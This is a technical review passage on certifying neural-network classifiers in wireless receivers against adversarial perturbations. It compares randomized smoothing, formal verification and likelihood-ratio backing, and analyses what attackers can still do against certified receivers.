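These averages include attacks with physical constraints. The perturbation must vary smoothly over time and across neighbouring subcarriers and follow the correlation between antennas, which makes it more like something a real channel could produce. On CSI-Bench, these constraints cut the attack's average success against activity recognition from 75.4% to 19.3%.

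For identification on CSI-Bench, however, the constrained attack succeeded more often (5.4% of cases) than the unconstrained one (2.2%). With the same budget, the unconstrained attacker can use any perturbation the constrained one can, so its search must have missed some that work. Because attacks can miss such perturbations, accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robustness.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes then compared adversarial training with randomized smoothing. They attacked both with a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, using 200 steps from each of 10 starting points. The perturbation had a tenth of the signal's power (10 dB below it). The table gives averages over the five networks, with accuracies in per cent.

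| Defence and measure | NTU-Fi, activity | NTU-Fi, identity | CSI-Bench, activity | CSI-Bench, identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no attack | 95.2 | 95.8 | 84.4 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 36.3 | 99.9 | 9.0 | 98.5 |
| Smoothing, no attack | 93.7 | 96.5 | 77.8 | 99.6 |
| Smoothing, under attack | 28.6 | 97.8 | 22.5 | 99.8 |
| Smoothing, certified accuracy | 82.1 | 82.5 | 39.1 | 86.1 |
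| Smoothing, mean certified radius | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Both defences do very well on identification, but the undefended networks were already hard to fool on that task. On activity recognition, neither defence protects most inputs. Adversarial training does better on NTU-Fi, and smoothing does better on CSI-Bench. These results are averages over networks that differ widely. On NTU-Fi, the standard deviation of the accuracy under attack is about 41 percentage points for each defence, so some networks must have stayed fairly accurate while others failed almost completely.

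For identification, the accuracies are higher under attack than without one. An attacker can always leave an input unchanged, so this could not happen if both figures were computed on the same inputs. The accuracies under attack may have been computed only on inputs that the classifier got right without an attack.

On activity recognition, certified accuracy is far higher than accuracy under attack. If the NTU-Fi certificates covered the 10 dB attack, at least 82.1% of inputs would have been classified correctly under it, but only 28.6% were. The two rows must therefore differ in perturbation size, in classifier (the smoothed one or its base network), or in both.

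After conversion, the perturbation sizes are far apart. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes add noise with variance σ_d²/2 to each number, at an operating point of 20 dB, and set any negative results to zero. The certificate still holds because this last step comes after the noise and so is part of the base classifier. The paper does not report σ_d, the number of votes or the confidence level, so the certified PSR can only be estimated as a range.

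If the added noise is 20 dB below the signal and all votes agree, the certified PSR at α = 0.001 rises from −66 dB with 100 votes to −58 dB with 100,000 on NTU-Fi, and from −58 to −50 dB on CSI-Bench. If the 20 dB refers to σ_d² rather than σ_d²/2, each figure is 3 dB lower. Even at the highest certified PSR, the attack in the table has about 60,000 times the certified power on NTU-Fi and 10,000 times on CSI-Bench. On NTU-Fi, the certificates cover only perturbations far weaker than those at −40 dB, which rarely fooled even the undefended networks.

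The main reason is input size. The term 10 log₁₀ d is 49 dB for NTU-Fi and 41 dB for CSI-Bench, compared with 24 dB for an RML2016.10a window. Certifying a PSR of −10 dB with 100,000 unanimous votes would require added noise about 600 times as strong as the signal on NTU-Fi and 100 times as strong on CSI-Bench.

The networks could probably tolerate more noise than they received. For NTU-Fi, the mean radius is 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.00 across the five networks. Networks this different are unlikely to have the same mean radius unless nearly all the certified inputs reached the maximum radius that the number of votes allows. When votes are unanimous, the radius grows in proportion to σ until the network starts to make mistakes.

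A receiver could also reduce the number of dimensions in which an attacker can act by averaging the CSI over neighbouring subcarriers and packets before classifying it, since human movement changes the channel slowly. If this left one independent number for every 100 in the input, the defence would need noise only in those dimensions, and the certified PSR could rise by up to 20 dB for the same S. The guarantee would still cover every perturbation of the original CSI, because averaging removes the parts of a perturbation outside those dimensions, whether or not the attacker respects the physics of the channel. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes apply their constraints only to the attacker, so the constraints don't strengthen their certificates.

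They conclude that smoothing provides the "strongest overall security posture" because it comes close to adversarial training on identification and adds a formal guarantee. The measured results alone do not clearly favour either defence on activity recognition. The guarantee covers very little attack power and applies to processed CSI, where they added their perturbations. They did not transmit any perturbations, and they leave over-the-air tests to future work.

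Smoothing also multiplies the computing time. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes estimate that, for activity recognition on NTU-Fi, a small device takes 1.12 milliseconds per input to run the fully connected network and 446 milliseconds to run LeNet, a convolutional network. Running 1,000 noisy copies one after another would take about 1.1 seconds with the fully connected network and more than seven minutes with LeNet. The fully connected network was also the hardest to fool on this task, with an average attack success of 4.2% before any defence, compared with 45.6% for LeNet. However, it needs more memory for its weights, 42.76 MiB compared with 12.43 MiB for LeNet.

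## Can robustness be proved without random sampling?

Randomized smoothing runs the network thousands of times for each certificate, and each certificate has a small chance of being false. A verifier uses the network's weights, without random samples, to try to prove that no perturbation in a given region changes the label. The proof applies to the original network, so the receiver runs the network only once per signal and adds no noise.

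### Turning a network into constraints

A verifier combines three sets of constraints. The first describes the region, for example by letting each of the 256 numbers in a window change by at most 0.001. The second describes the network, with one equation per neuron. The third requires a wrong answer, meaning some other modulation scores at least as high as the correct one. An input that satisfies all the constraints is a counterexample. If the verifier shows no such input exists, the prediction is the same throughout the region. If it runs out of time first, the result is inconclusive.

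The equations are easy to handle except where a neuron applies a ReLU, max(0, v), to its weighted sum v. When v is negative, the neuron is off and outputs 0. Otherwise, it is on and outputs v. If no perturbation in the region can change the sign of v, the neuron acts as a linear function. The verifier therefore needs bounds on v.

Interval bounds take the least computation. Suppose a neuron computes v = 2I − 3Q from a sample with I = 0.5 and Q = 0.2, so v = 0.4. If the attacker can change I and Q by up to 0.1 each, v changes by at most 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and lies between −0.1 and 0.9. The neuron can therefore switch off, and its output lies between 0 and 0.9. If the attacker's change is instead limited to an ℓ2 norm of 0.1, v changes by at most 0.1 × √(2² + 3²), or about 0.36, and the neuron stays on.

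The program passes the intervals from layer to layer, which takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The result is sound, but it ignores the fact that neurons share inputs. Take a tiny network with one input t, which is 0 without an attack and can move by up to 1 in either direction. It has two neurons,

h₁ = max(0, t) and h₂ = max(0, t − 0.5),

and the margin of the correct label is

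m = 0.6 − h₁ + 2h₂.

The intervals are 0 to 1 for h₁ and 0 to 0.5 for h₂, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4. This bound combines h₁ = 1, which requires t = 1, with h₂ = 0, which requires t to be at most 0.5, so no input attains it. The true minimum is 0.1, at t = 0.5, so the prediction is constant, but interval bounds cannot prove it.

### Replacing each ReLU with straight lines

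A linear relaxation keeps track of how a neuron's output depends on its input. If v lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output h satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ v and h ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

The three lines form a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. Every constraint is now linear, so a linear program can find the smallest margin under the relaxation. This minimum is a sound lower bound on the true smallest margin, because the triangle contains every input-output pair the neuron can produce, as well as some it can't. In the example, the relaxation allows h₁ to be as large as (t + 1)/2. The bound is now −0.15, which is closer to the true value of 0.1 but still negative, so it doesn't prove robustness.

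Solving a linear program for every input is slow for large networks. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that the best tools have converged on a faster method, linear bound propagation. It replaces the two lower lines with a single line, h ≥ αv, whose slope α can be any value from 0 to 1. It then substitutes these lines backwards through the network until the margin has a lower bound that depends only on the input.

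Every slope gives a valid bound, but some bounds are much tighter. For h₂ in the example, a slope of 1 gives a lower bound of −2.4 on the margin, a slope of 0 gives −0.4, and a slope of 0.25 gives −0.15, which equals the linear program's bound. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, improves the slopes by gradient ascent on a graphics processor.

### Searching the remaining cases

To make the constraints exact, the verifier can add a variable a for each neuron that might switch, with a = 0 for off and a = 1 for on:

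h ≥ 0, h ≥ v, h ≤ a·u and h ≤ v − l(1 − a).

The third constraint forces h to be 0 when a = 0, and the fourth forces h to equal v when a = 1. This is called a mixed-integer program because some variables must be whole numbers. A solver would return the example's true minimum of 0.1. However, 50 neurons that can switch have about 10¹⁵ combinations of states, and the solver has to rule out all of them, preferably in large groups.

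Branch and bound does this by splitting the problem on one neuron at a time and applying the relaxation to each part. Suppose the verifier splits on h₁. When t ≤ 0, h₁ is 0 and the margin is at least 0.6. When t ≥ 0, h₁ equals t and the relaxation gives a margin of at least 0.1. Both bounds are positive, so one split completes the proof. If a bound were negative, the verifier would split that part again or find a real counterexample. This procedure can eventually settle any robustness question about a ReLU network, but the time it takes can grow exponentially. Tools usually try an attack such as PGD first, since a single counterexample ends the search.

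### Training networks that are easy to verify

In an ordinarily trained network, so many neurons may be able to switch that the bounds are useless. Certified training adjusts the weights to make the bounds tight. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the perturbation δ̂ that an attack finds, which may be below the worst loss. Certified training lowers an upper bound L̄ on the worst loss:

L(x + δ̂) ≤ max L(x + δ) ≤ L̄(x).

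Wong and Kolter derive L̄ from the triangle relaxation. Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, and any feasible solution of the dual gives a valid bound. They compute a feasible solution with a calculation much like the backward pass of ordinary training, so the training algorithm can differentiate the bound and improve it. Their 5.8% upper bound on digit-recognition error is for a network trained this way.

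In 2018, Gowal and colleagues used plain intervals instead, a method called interval bound propagation. Intervals give looser bounds for any given network, but they take little computation, and training can change the weights until the looseness matters less. Training usually starts with a tiny perturbation region and enlarges it gradually, because intervals for the full region are too wide at first to guide it.

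Newer methods combine the interval loss with the loss under an attack. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for six image classifiers trained with one of these methods. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The limits apply to each colour value, and the other figures are percentages of the test images.

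| Data and limit | Network | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

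At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard network, but it may not be less robust. Its true robust accuracy lies between 60.3% and 74.6%, while the standard network's lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. Ladner and colleagues regard verification time as a bottleneck for this kind of research, because a better network is of limited use if nobody can finish verifying it.

### How large a network can be

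In the 2025 competition, seven tools answered questions about networks with a few hundred to 138 million parameters. The table shows how many questions α,β-CROWN settled in some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Verified | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
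| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG16, for ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled every question about VGG16, the largest network, but some of those questions let the attacker change only one pixel. It left open more than a third of the questions about the transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. The results also depend on how the questions were chosen. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer benchmark, had removed images that a simple method could verify or for which PGD found an adversarial example, so these counts are not certified accuracies.

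VT-CNN2 has 2.8 million weights and only 256 inputs, so its size alone should not prevent a proof of robustness. But the CIFAR-100 networks were trained with bound propagation, and the usual training of VT-CNN2 does nothing to keep its bounds tight.

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. A deliberately simple tool that used PGD and bound propagation without branching settled 1,551. It gave 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, though it ran on a machine without a graphics processor.

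Some tools in the competitions also gave unsound answers. One benchmark in 2025 had 50 questions, all with hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but two other tools, NeuralSAT and CORA, reported proofs for 12 and 18 of the questions. On the CIFAR-100 networks, a tool called NNV reported 190 proofs out of 200. When the organisers allowed counterexamples a rounding error of one millionth, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the same input can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, so a counterexample found on one machine may fail on another.

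### Verifying a semantic communication link

*Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) applies these tools to a wireless system. In semantic communication, the transmitter sends only what the receiver needs for a task, here classifying an image. An encoder network compresses the image into 16, 32 or 64 numbers (the latent dimension), the channel adds noise, a decoder network rebuilds an image, and a task network classifies it. The system has about 160,000 parameters.

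The attacker in the VSCAN framework uses the kind of trained noise generator that Bahramali and colleagues introduced, which turns a random input, or trigger, into a perturbation.

1. It encodes the generator as a mixed-integer program, with a power limit on each number in the output, and computes the smallest and largest value that each number can take. These limits form a box that contains every output the generator can produce from a given range of triggers.
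2. It joins the encoder, decoder and task network into one network. Besides the attacker's noise, the inputs are the channel noise, limited to three standard deviations, and the strength of a blur applied to the image. Blurring adds one variable, whereas changing every pixel independently would add hundreds or thousands.
3. It searches for a misclassification with an attack. The box can contain noise that the generator cannot produce, so VSCAN checks whether a real trigger causes the error. If the attack fails, NeuralSAT or α,β-CROWN tries to prove that there is no misclassification.

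Le and colleagues tested ten images from each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures, with ten trigger ranges and three noise limits. VSCAN verified 263 of the resulting 600 properties and found attacks on 291, including 232 on CIFAR-10. If both counts come from the same verifier, 46 properties remained undecided. PGD also found attacks on 291, and random sampling from the generator succeeded on about 241.

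They then examined 900 more properties to test how noise power and latent dimension affect the result. The noise limit in the first table is the greatest power the attacker can put into any one number, relative to the signal's average power. Le and colleagues abbreviate it as PNR, but it corresponds to a PSR because it is measured relative to the signal. Each row covers 300 properties, and the last two columns give the numbers attacked, verified and undecided.

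| Noise limit | Attacked by PGD | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 dB | 65 | 64 / 64 / 172 | 66 / 81 / 153 |
| 0 dB | 104 | 104 / 28 / 168 | 103 / 48 / 149 |
| 5 dB | 123 | 128 / 20 / 152 | 125 / 35 / 140 |

| Latent dimension | Attacked by PGD | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 106 | 107 / 98 / 95 | 105 / 150 / 45 |
| 32 | 95 | 98 / 13 / 189 | 95 / 13 / 192 |
| 64 | 91 | 91 / 1 / 208 | 94 / 1 / 205 |

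Each verifier's totals are the same in both tables, so the tables appear to sort the same 900 properties in two ways.

The evidence that power matters is convincing. As the power limit rises from −5 to 5 dB, successful attacks nearly double and proofs fall by more than half. The evidence about dimension is much weaker. Le and colleagues write that 16-dimensional links are more secure than 64-dimensional ones, and they recommend compact representations. But with 64 dimensions, NeuralSAT found fewer attacks (94, compared with 105) and ran out of time on 205 properties.

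An undecided property may be robust or vulnerable. NeuralSAT's results imply that between 150 and 195 of the 300 properties are robust with 16 dimensions, and between 1 and 206 with 64, so the larger link might be more robust. The experiment does show that smaller links are easier to verify. Longer runs might settle more of the properties, since the time limit appears to have been 60 seconds.

NeuralSAT's additional proofs also need checking. With 16 dimensions, it verified 150 properties, while α,β-CROWN verified 98. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to NeuralSAT's ability to choose its settings for each problem. That may be right, but NeuralSAT produced 12 false proofs in the 2025 competition. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN.

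The proof also assumes that channel noise stays within three standard deviations in each dimension, so it covers a smaller share of transmissions as the number of dimensions grows. Gaussian noise stays within this limit 99.73% of the time in a single dimension. If the noise is independent in each dimension, at least one value exceeds the limit in about 4% of transmissions with 16 dimensions and 16% with 64. Covering 99% of transmissions with 64 dimensions would require a limit of about 3.8 standard deviations, which would enlarge the region and make the proof harder.

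The proofs also cover a narrow range of attacks. Each trigger range spans a tenth of the possible values for the clothing pictures, for example from −1 to −0.8, and a hundredth for CIFAR-10. The paper's notation indicates that all the numbers in a trigger lie in the same range. If so, the ten ranges for a 16-number trigger cover only about 10⁻¹⁵ of all the triggers the generator accepts for the clothing pictures, and 10⁻³¹ for CIFAR-10. The noise boxes may contain outputs for other triggers, but the proofs don't guarantee this. They also don't cover a different generator whose output falls outside the boxes. A box doesn't have to contain zero noise, so a proof at −5 dB does not imply that weaker perturbations are harmless.

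The 600 properties involve only 20 images, one per class from each dataset, so 44% is not an estimate of certified accuracy on new images.

### Backing a network with a likelihood-ratio test

Wang and Sahay (2025), in *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing*, instead check a neural network's answers with a statistical test. Their eight-antenna receiver decides whether a signal of interest has appeared alongside an interfering one, or estimates the signal's direction. A convolutional network gives a quick answer, which the receiver uses to start processing the signal while it runs the slower generalised likelihood-ratio test. This test measures how much better the data fit a model with the signal than one without it. If the two answers differ, the receiver starts again with the test's answer.

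The test uses covariance matrices, which record how the signals at each pair of antennas vary together. It compares the matrix from one stretch of time, R_old, with that from the next, R_new:

T = tr[(R_old + βI)⁻¹ R_new].

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the small term βI stabilises the inverse. A new signal raises T, and the receiver reports a detection when T exceeds a threshold chosen to give 5% false alarms. It finds the signal's direction by taking the strongest component of the same matrix product and selecting whichever of 61 directions matches it best.

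The theorem states that a perturbation with a norm of at most ε changes the covariance by at most C₁ε + C₂ε², where the constants depend on the norm, the number of samples and the signal's strength. In a simpler form, the inequality in the proof limits the relative change in the covariance to 2r + r², where r is the size of the perturbation divided by the size of the signal (both measured by their largest singular value). For r = 0.1 this limit is 21%, so in the worst case the relative change in the covariance is about twice that in the signal.

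This limits the change in the covariance, not in the decision, so it is not a certified radius. Suppose T is 10% below the threshold and the attacker can make the signal 10% larger in the second stretch only. R_new and T then both grow by 21%, and the receiver reports a signal that may not be there. That perturbation is 20 dB weaker than the signal in the second stretch. A certificate would have to show that no allowed perturbation can move T across the threshold.

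Wang and Sahay argue that T changes little as long as R_old is well conditioned, and that βI ensures this. They do not compute how much T can change. With their β of 10⁻⁶, the added term guarantees only that the inverse has a norm of at most 10⁶. The theorem therefore does not prove their claim that the system withstands any adaptive attacker within the norm limit.

In the simulations, at an SNR of 0 dB, the network's accuracy fell as the PSR rose, especially for direction finding. Adversarial training and a denoiser helped at moderate PSRs but failed at higher ones, while the likelihood-ratio test stayed accurate throughout. But FGSM and PGD targeted the network's loss, and no attack was designed to mislead the test. Since the receiver always ends up with the test's answer, the network makes it faster but not more robust. An attacker who fools only the network can still force the receiver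 to repeat its work.

The test also assumes Gaussian data. Wang and Sahay exclude attackers who change the data's distribution or alter the covariance matrices directly. But in their direction-finding experiment, they describe adding the perturbation to those matrices, which seems to put the experiment outside the theorem's scope.

### Verification compared with smoothing

When the limit on the change to each input number is small, the best figures for verification and smoothing are similar. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images with smoothing, and verification certified 66.0% for the standard network in the table above. At 8/255, verification reaches 35.5%, while smoothing certified 24% at almost exactly the equivalent ℓ2 radius. These are different networks from different years, but the pattern fits the theory, because converting smoothing's ℓ2 radius into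 a limit on each number divides it by √d.

The natural limit on radio perturbations is on energy, but most verification benchmarks describe the allowed region as a box. To cover every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 (a PSR of −20 dB for a unit-energy window), a box must let each number in the window change by up to 0.1. In a window of constant amplitude, no number is larger than 0.088, so the box would contain the all-zero window. Boxes around two such windows with different modulations would both contain it, so no classifier could certify both. A verifier for radio should therefore use the ℓ2 region directly, as in the one-neuron calculation above, where the energy limit kept the neuron on.

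Smoothing scales better to networks with complicated layers, because it only has to run the network. It also becomes more powerful when the input has few dimensions. If a semantic receiver added noise 10 dB below the signal to a 16-number latent vector, 10,000 unanimous votes would certify a PSR of about −12 dB at α = 0.001. With 64 numbers, the figure would be −18 dB. Both are below VSCAN's noise limits, but the certificate would cover every perturbation up to that power. Nobody knows how often the votes would be unanimous, because Le and colleagues did not test smoothing.

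Verification can give an exact answer, whereas smoothing certifies only the radius that its votes support, but the search may take too long for a working receiver. VSCAN's median time was 10 to 12 seconds per property on a powerful graphics processor. But interval bounds need only two passes through the network, which is fast enough to check each window as it arrives. They would require a network trained for them, and neither of the papers that applied smoothing to RML2016.10a trained one.

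Unlike smoothing, a verifier needs the weights and an exact description of every layer. Its proofs have no sampling error, but rounding or software errors can still make them false. Nobody states the probability of these errors in advance, whereas smoothing has a stated error probability, α. To reduce the risk of false proofs, Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require tools to output their proofs so that a separate program could check them.

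## What can an attacker still do to a certified receiver?

An attacker can defeat a certified radius by delivering more power than it covers, or by altering the signal in ways that are large in ℓ2 norm but leave the modulation unchanged. An attacker can also aim only to make the receiver abstain, or tamper with the network before certification.

### How far away the attacker must be

The certificate holds for any channel between attacker and receiver. If the channel turns the transmitted perturbation δ into H_ar δ, the predicted label does not change as long as ‖H_ar δ‖₂ is below the certified radius.

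In practice, the owner of a site can limit only what strangers transmit and from where. Take the certified PSR of −24 dB calculated earlier for a 128-sample window with 10,000 unanimous votes. Received power falls with distance d as 1/dⁿ, where the path-loss exponent n is 2 in free space and usually higher among obstacles. If the attacker and the legitimate sender have equal transmit powers and antenna gains, then

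PSR = 10 n log₁₀(d_sender / d_attacker).

For this to be −24 dB, the attacker must be 10^(2.4/n) times as far away as the sender, which is about 16 times for n = 2 and 5 times for n = 3.5. If the sender is 100 metres away, the certificate covers attackers beyond about 1.6 kilometres in free space (n = 2), or about 485 metres for n = 3.5.

Each decibel of extra transmit power or antenna gain counts directly against the certificate. The table gives the required ratio of distances.

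| Attacker's advantage over the sender | Path-loss exponent 2 | Path-loss exponent 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 4.8 |
| 10 dB | 50 | 9.4 |
| 20 dB | 158 | 18 |
| 30 dB | 501 | 35 |

A directional antenna can add 10 dB to the attacker's signal without more transmitter power. An attacker with a clear view of the receiver gains even more if the sender is behind walls. Suppose both signals lose the same power over the first metre, after which the path-loss exponent is 3.5 for the sender and 2 for the attacker. A sender 100 metres away then loses another 70 dB, while an attacker would have to be 50 kilometres away to lose another 94 dB.

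With fading, distance determines only the probability that the perturbation exceeds the certified PSR. If both paths have independent Rayleigh fading that stays constant over the window, the chance that fading raises the attacker's received power relative to the sender's by a factor of at least t is 1/(1 + t). At exactly the distances in the first row, the perturbation exceeds the certified PSR half the time. Reducing that to 1% takes a 20 dB margin, so the ratios become 158 and 18. Even with that margin, an attacker who tries under 100 independent fades has a 63% chance of exceeding the limit at least once. The proof no longer applies above the limit, although the receiver may still label the signal correctly.

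Several attackers can also combine. Two who synchronise their signals double the amplitude at the receiver, which is worth 6 dB.

### What a power monitor can add

A receiver could reject windows whose total power is too high. A perturbation 24 dB below the signal and uncorrelated with it raises the total by only 0.4%. At an SNR of 10 dB, receiver noise alone makes the measured power of a 128-sample window vary by about 3.7% (one standard deviation), even if the signal has constant amplitude. A perturbation 10 dB below the signal raises the total by 9%, which a monitor would often notice.

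An attacker who knows the signal can avoid raising the power at all. The energy of the received window is

‖x + δ‖₂² = ‖x‖₂² + 2x·δ + ‖δ‖₂²,

which equals ‖x‖₂² whenever x·δ = −‖δ‖₂²/2. At −10 dB, this requires only a slight tilt away from the signal, and the attacker can still choose the rest of the perturbation freely. In general, a power measurement gives a lower bound on the perturbation's norm, namely the difference between the norms of the received and clean windows. It can therefore show that a perturbation was too large for the certificate, but it can't prove that one was small enough.

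The monitor is more useful against an attacker who doesn't know the signal's phase and cannot arrange this cancellation. Measuring the channel while the sender is silent also helps, but only if the attacker is transmitting at that time.

### Phase, frequency, gain and timing

Any change to a window can be written as an added perturbation, δ = x′ − x, but a harmless change may have a large norm. If every I/Q sample rotates by an angle φ, the relative size of the perturbation is

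‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ = 2 sin(φ/2).

A 10° rotation has a relative size of 0.174, or a PSR of about −15 dB. A certificate at −24 dB covers rotations of up to 3.6°. A gain change multiplies the window by a factor a and has a relative size of |a − 1|. A time shift has a relative size of √(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the window and its shifted copy. The table applies these formulas to a window of 128 samples at one million samples a second. For the frequency offset, it assumes constant amplitude and a phase error that starts at zero.

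| Change | Equivalent PSR | Largest change covered at −24 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 10° | −15 dB | 3.6° |
| Gain increase of 1 dB | −18 dB | 0.5 dB |
| Frequency offset of 2,400 Hz | 0 dB | 136 Hz |
| Time shift with a correlation of 0.95 | −10 dB | correlation of at least 0.998 |

A frequency offset of 2,400 Hz is one part per million of a 2.4 GHz carrier. It rotates the last sample in the window by about 110°, so the perturbation is as large as the signal.

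An attacker who can only add a transmission must supply all of the perturbation's power. Rotating someone else's signal by 10° takes a carefully aligned perturbation at −15 dB relative to that signal, measured at the receiver. But an attacker disguising the modulation of their own transmission can change its phase, frequency or timing without using extra power. *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that misleads a signal classifier with a reconfigurable intelligent surface, a panel of electronically controlled reflectors. The panel redirects the sender's own power, so limiting the attacker's transmit power does not bound the perturbation.

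An attacker can also tamper with the pilots, which takes little energy. A receiver estimates the channel from the pilots and divides the data by the estimate. If an attacker adds a signal with a tenth of the pilot's amplitude, 90° out of phase with it, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 1 + 0.1i, and every data sample that depends on it rotates by 5.7°. The change to the data window has a PSR of −20 dB, although the attacker transmitted only during the pilot. With one pilot for every 100 data samples, the attack takes a hundredth of the energy needed to perturb the data directly by the same amount. If the attacker nearly cancels the pilot, the receiver divides by a number close to zero and the error has no upper limit.

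Many of these changes occur without an attacker. *A light neural network for modulation detection under impairments* (Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux, 2020) simulated random phase shifts, delays, sampling rates and frequency offsets, and trained a modulation classifier to ignore them. In *RF Signal Classification with Synthetic Training Data and its Real-World Performance* (2022), adding frequency offsets of up to 250 Hz to simulated training data greatly improved accuracy on real signals, while adding random phase offsets made little difference because the network already ignored absolute phase. But several of the classifiers compared in *LinksIQ* (2020) lost much of their accuracy under unknown rotations when the receiver had captured only part of the transmitter's band.

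A receiver can also estimate the phase and frequency offsets and correct them before classification, which raised accuracy in *A Learnable Distortion Correction Module for Modulation Recognition* (2018). These measurements, made under ordinary impairments, suggest that a classifier can tolerate much larger rotations than an ℓ2 certificate covers. They don't prove this for a given window, and an attacker could try to mislead the correction step.

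### Gain control and normalisation

Most receivers adjust the signal's level before classification, which changes the shape of the certified region. Suppose the receiver divides each window by its norm, adds noise, and certifies a radius R around the resulting unit-energy window. The label is then constant for every received signal whose direction is close enough to that of x, whatever its strength. In the original signal space, this region is a cone. The largest ball around x that fits inside it has the radius

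‖x‖₂ · R √(1 − R²/4).

For R = 0.063, the square root is 0.9995, so the certificate covers almost exactly the same additive perturbations as before, plus every change of gain.

Dividing by the largest amplitude in the window is much worse. If the attacker doubles one of the 128 samples of a constant-amplitude signal, the perturbation is 21 dB below the signal. The receiver then halves all the other samples, so the resulting change to the normalised window is only 6 dB below the signal. The scaling makes the perturbation 15 dB stronger relative to the signal, and a certificate for the normalised window has to allow for that.

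Automatic gain control adjusts an amplifier to the recent signal level, so a strong burst just before the window can lower the gain during the window. The burst ends before the window starts, so a limit on the perturbation within the window does not cover it.

Engineers can avoid some of these complications by adding the noise before any digital scaling. The scaling is then part of the base classifier, and the radius stays at σΦ⁻¹(p_A) in the units of the unscaled signal. But σ must be fixed in advance, because the smoothing theorem requires the same σ at x and at x + δ. If the receiver sets σ from the measured power, an attacker can influence it.

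### Voting over rotated copies

Randomized smoothing can cover rotations if the receiver also rotates the noisy copies at random. The angles of successive rotations add, so the theorem applies to the angle just as it does to an added signal. With random Gaussian angles of standard deviation 20° and 90% of the votes for one label, the receiver can certify every rotation of up to about 26°.

For phase, uniform random angles between 0° and 360° are better still. Rotating the input doesn't change the distribution of the copies, so the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every rotation. Random rotation combines easily with added Gaussian noise, because rotating the noise doesn't change its distribution. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) states Cohen and colleagues' theorem for random as well as deterministic base classifiers, so the random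 rotation can be part of the base classifier. The label is then constant for any rotation followed by any added perturbation with a norm below σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Frequency offsets also add up, as do gains measured in decibels. Time shifts are harder to handle because a shift pushes samples out at one end of the window, so the receiver needs spare samples on both sides. Shifting by a fraction of a sample also requires interpolation. Two interpolated shifts do not exactly equal one shift by their total, so a proof has to bound the difference.

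The base classifier must still recognise the signal in most of the altered copies. That may be easy for modulation classification, which does not depend on absolute phase. But fingerprinting classifiers can identify a device by its frequency offset, which voting over random offsets would hide.

### Forcing the receiver to abstain

An attacker who cannot change the label may still be able to make the receiver abstain. In one of the two examples from Kim and colleagues, the correct label received 14 of 20 votes under attack, and the receiver abstained. Plain jamming can also stop a classifier from working, but a perturbation computed from the classifier's gradient usually needs much less power.

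Guaranteeing an answer requires a larger radius than guaranteeing the label. If the receiver accepts only windows whose radius is at least the attack budget, a clean window needs twice that radius to be sure of passing under attack. A clean radius equivalent to −24 dB therefore guarantees an answer only against attacks of up to −30 dB, ignoring sampling error. To stay within that limit at equal power, the attacker would have to be 32 times as far away as the sender for n = 2, or 7 times for n = 3.5.

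The damage depends on what the receiver does when it abstains. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, give the average cost per input as

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback,

where a is the share of inputs on which the system abstains. If the fallback costs 100 times as much as the model, an attack that raises a from 2% to 80% raises the average cost from 3 to 81 times that of the model alone. If the fallback is a person, the queue may simply stop moving. A cheap fallback shifts the damage to accuracy. With a model that is right 90% of the time and a fallback that is right 60% of the time, the same attack lowers overall accuracy from 89% to 66%.

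### Using certificates to find smaller attacks

A certificate tells an attacker where not to look. *Et Tu Certifications* turns this into an attack on certified image classifiers, in two stages.

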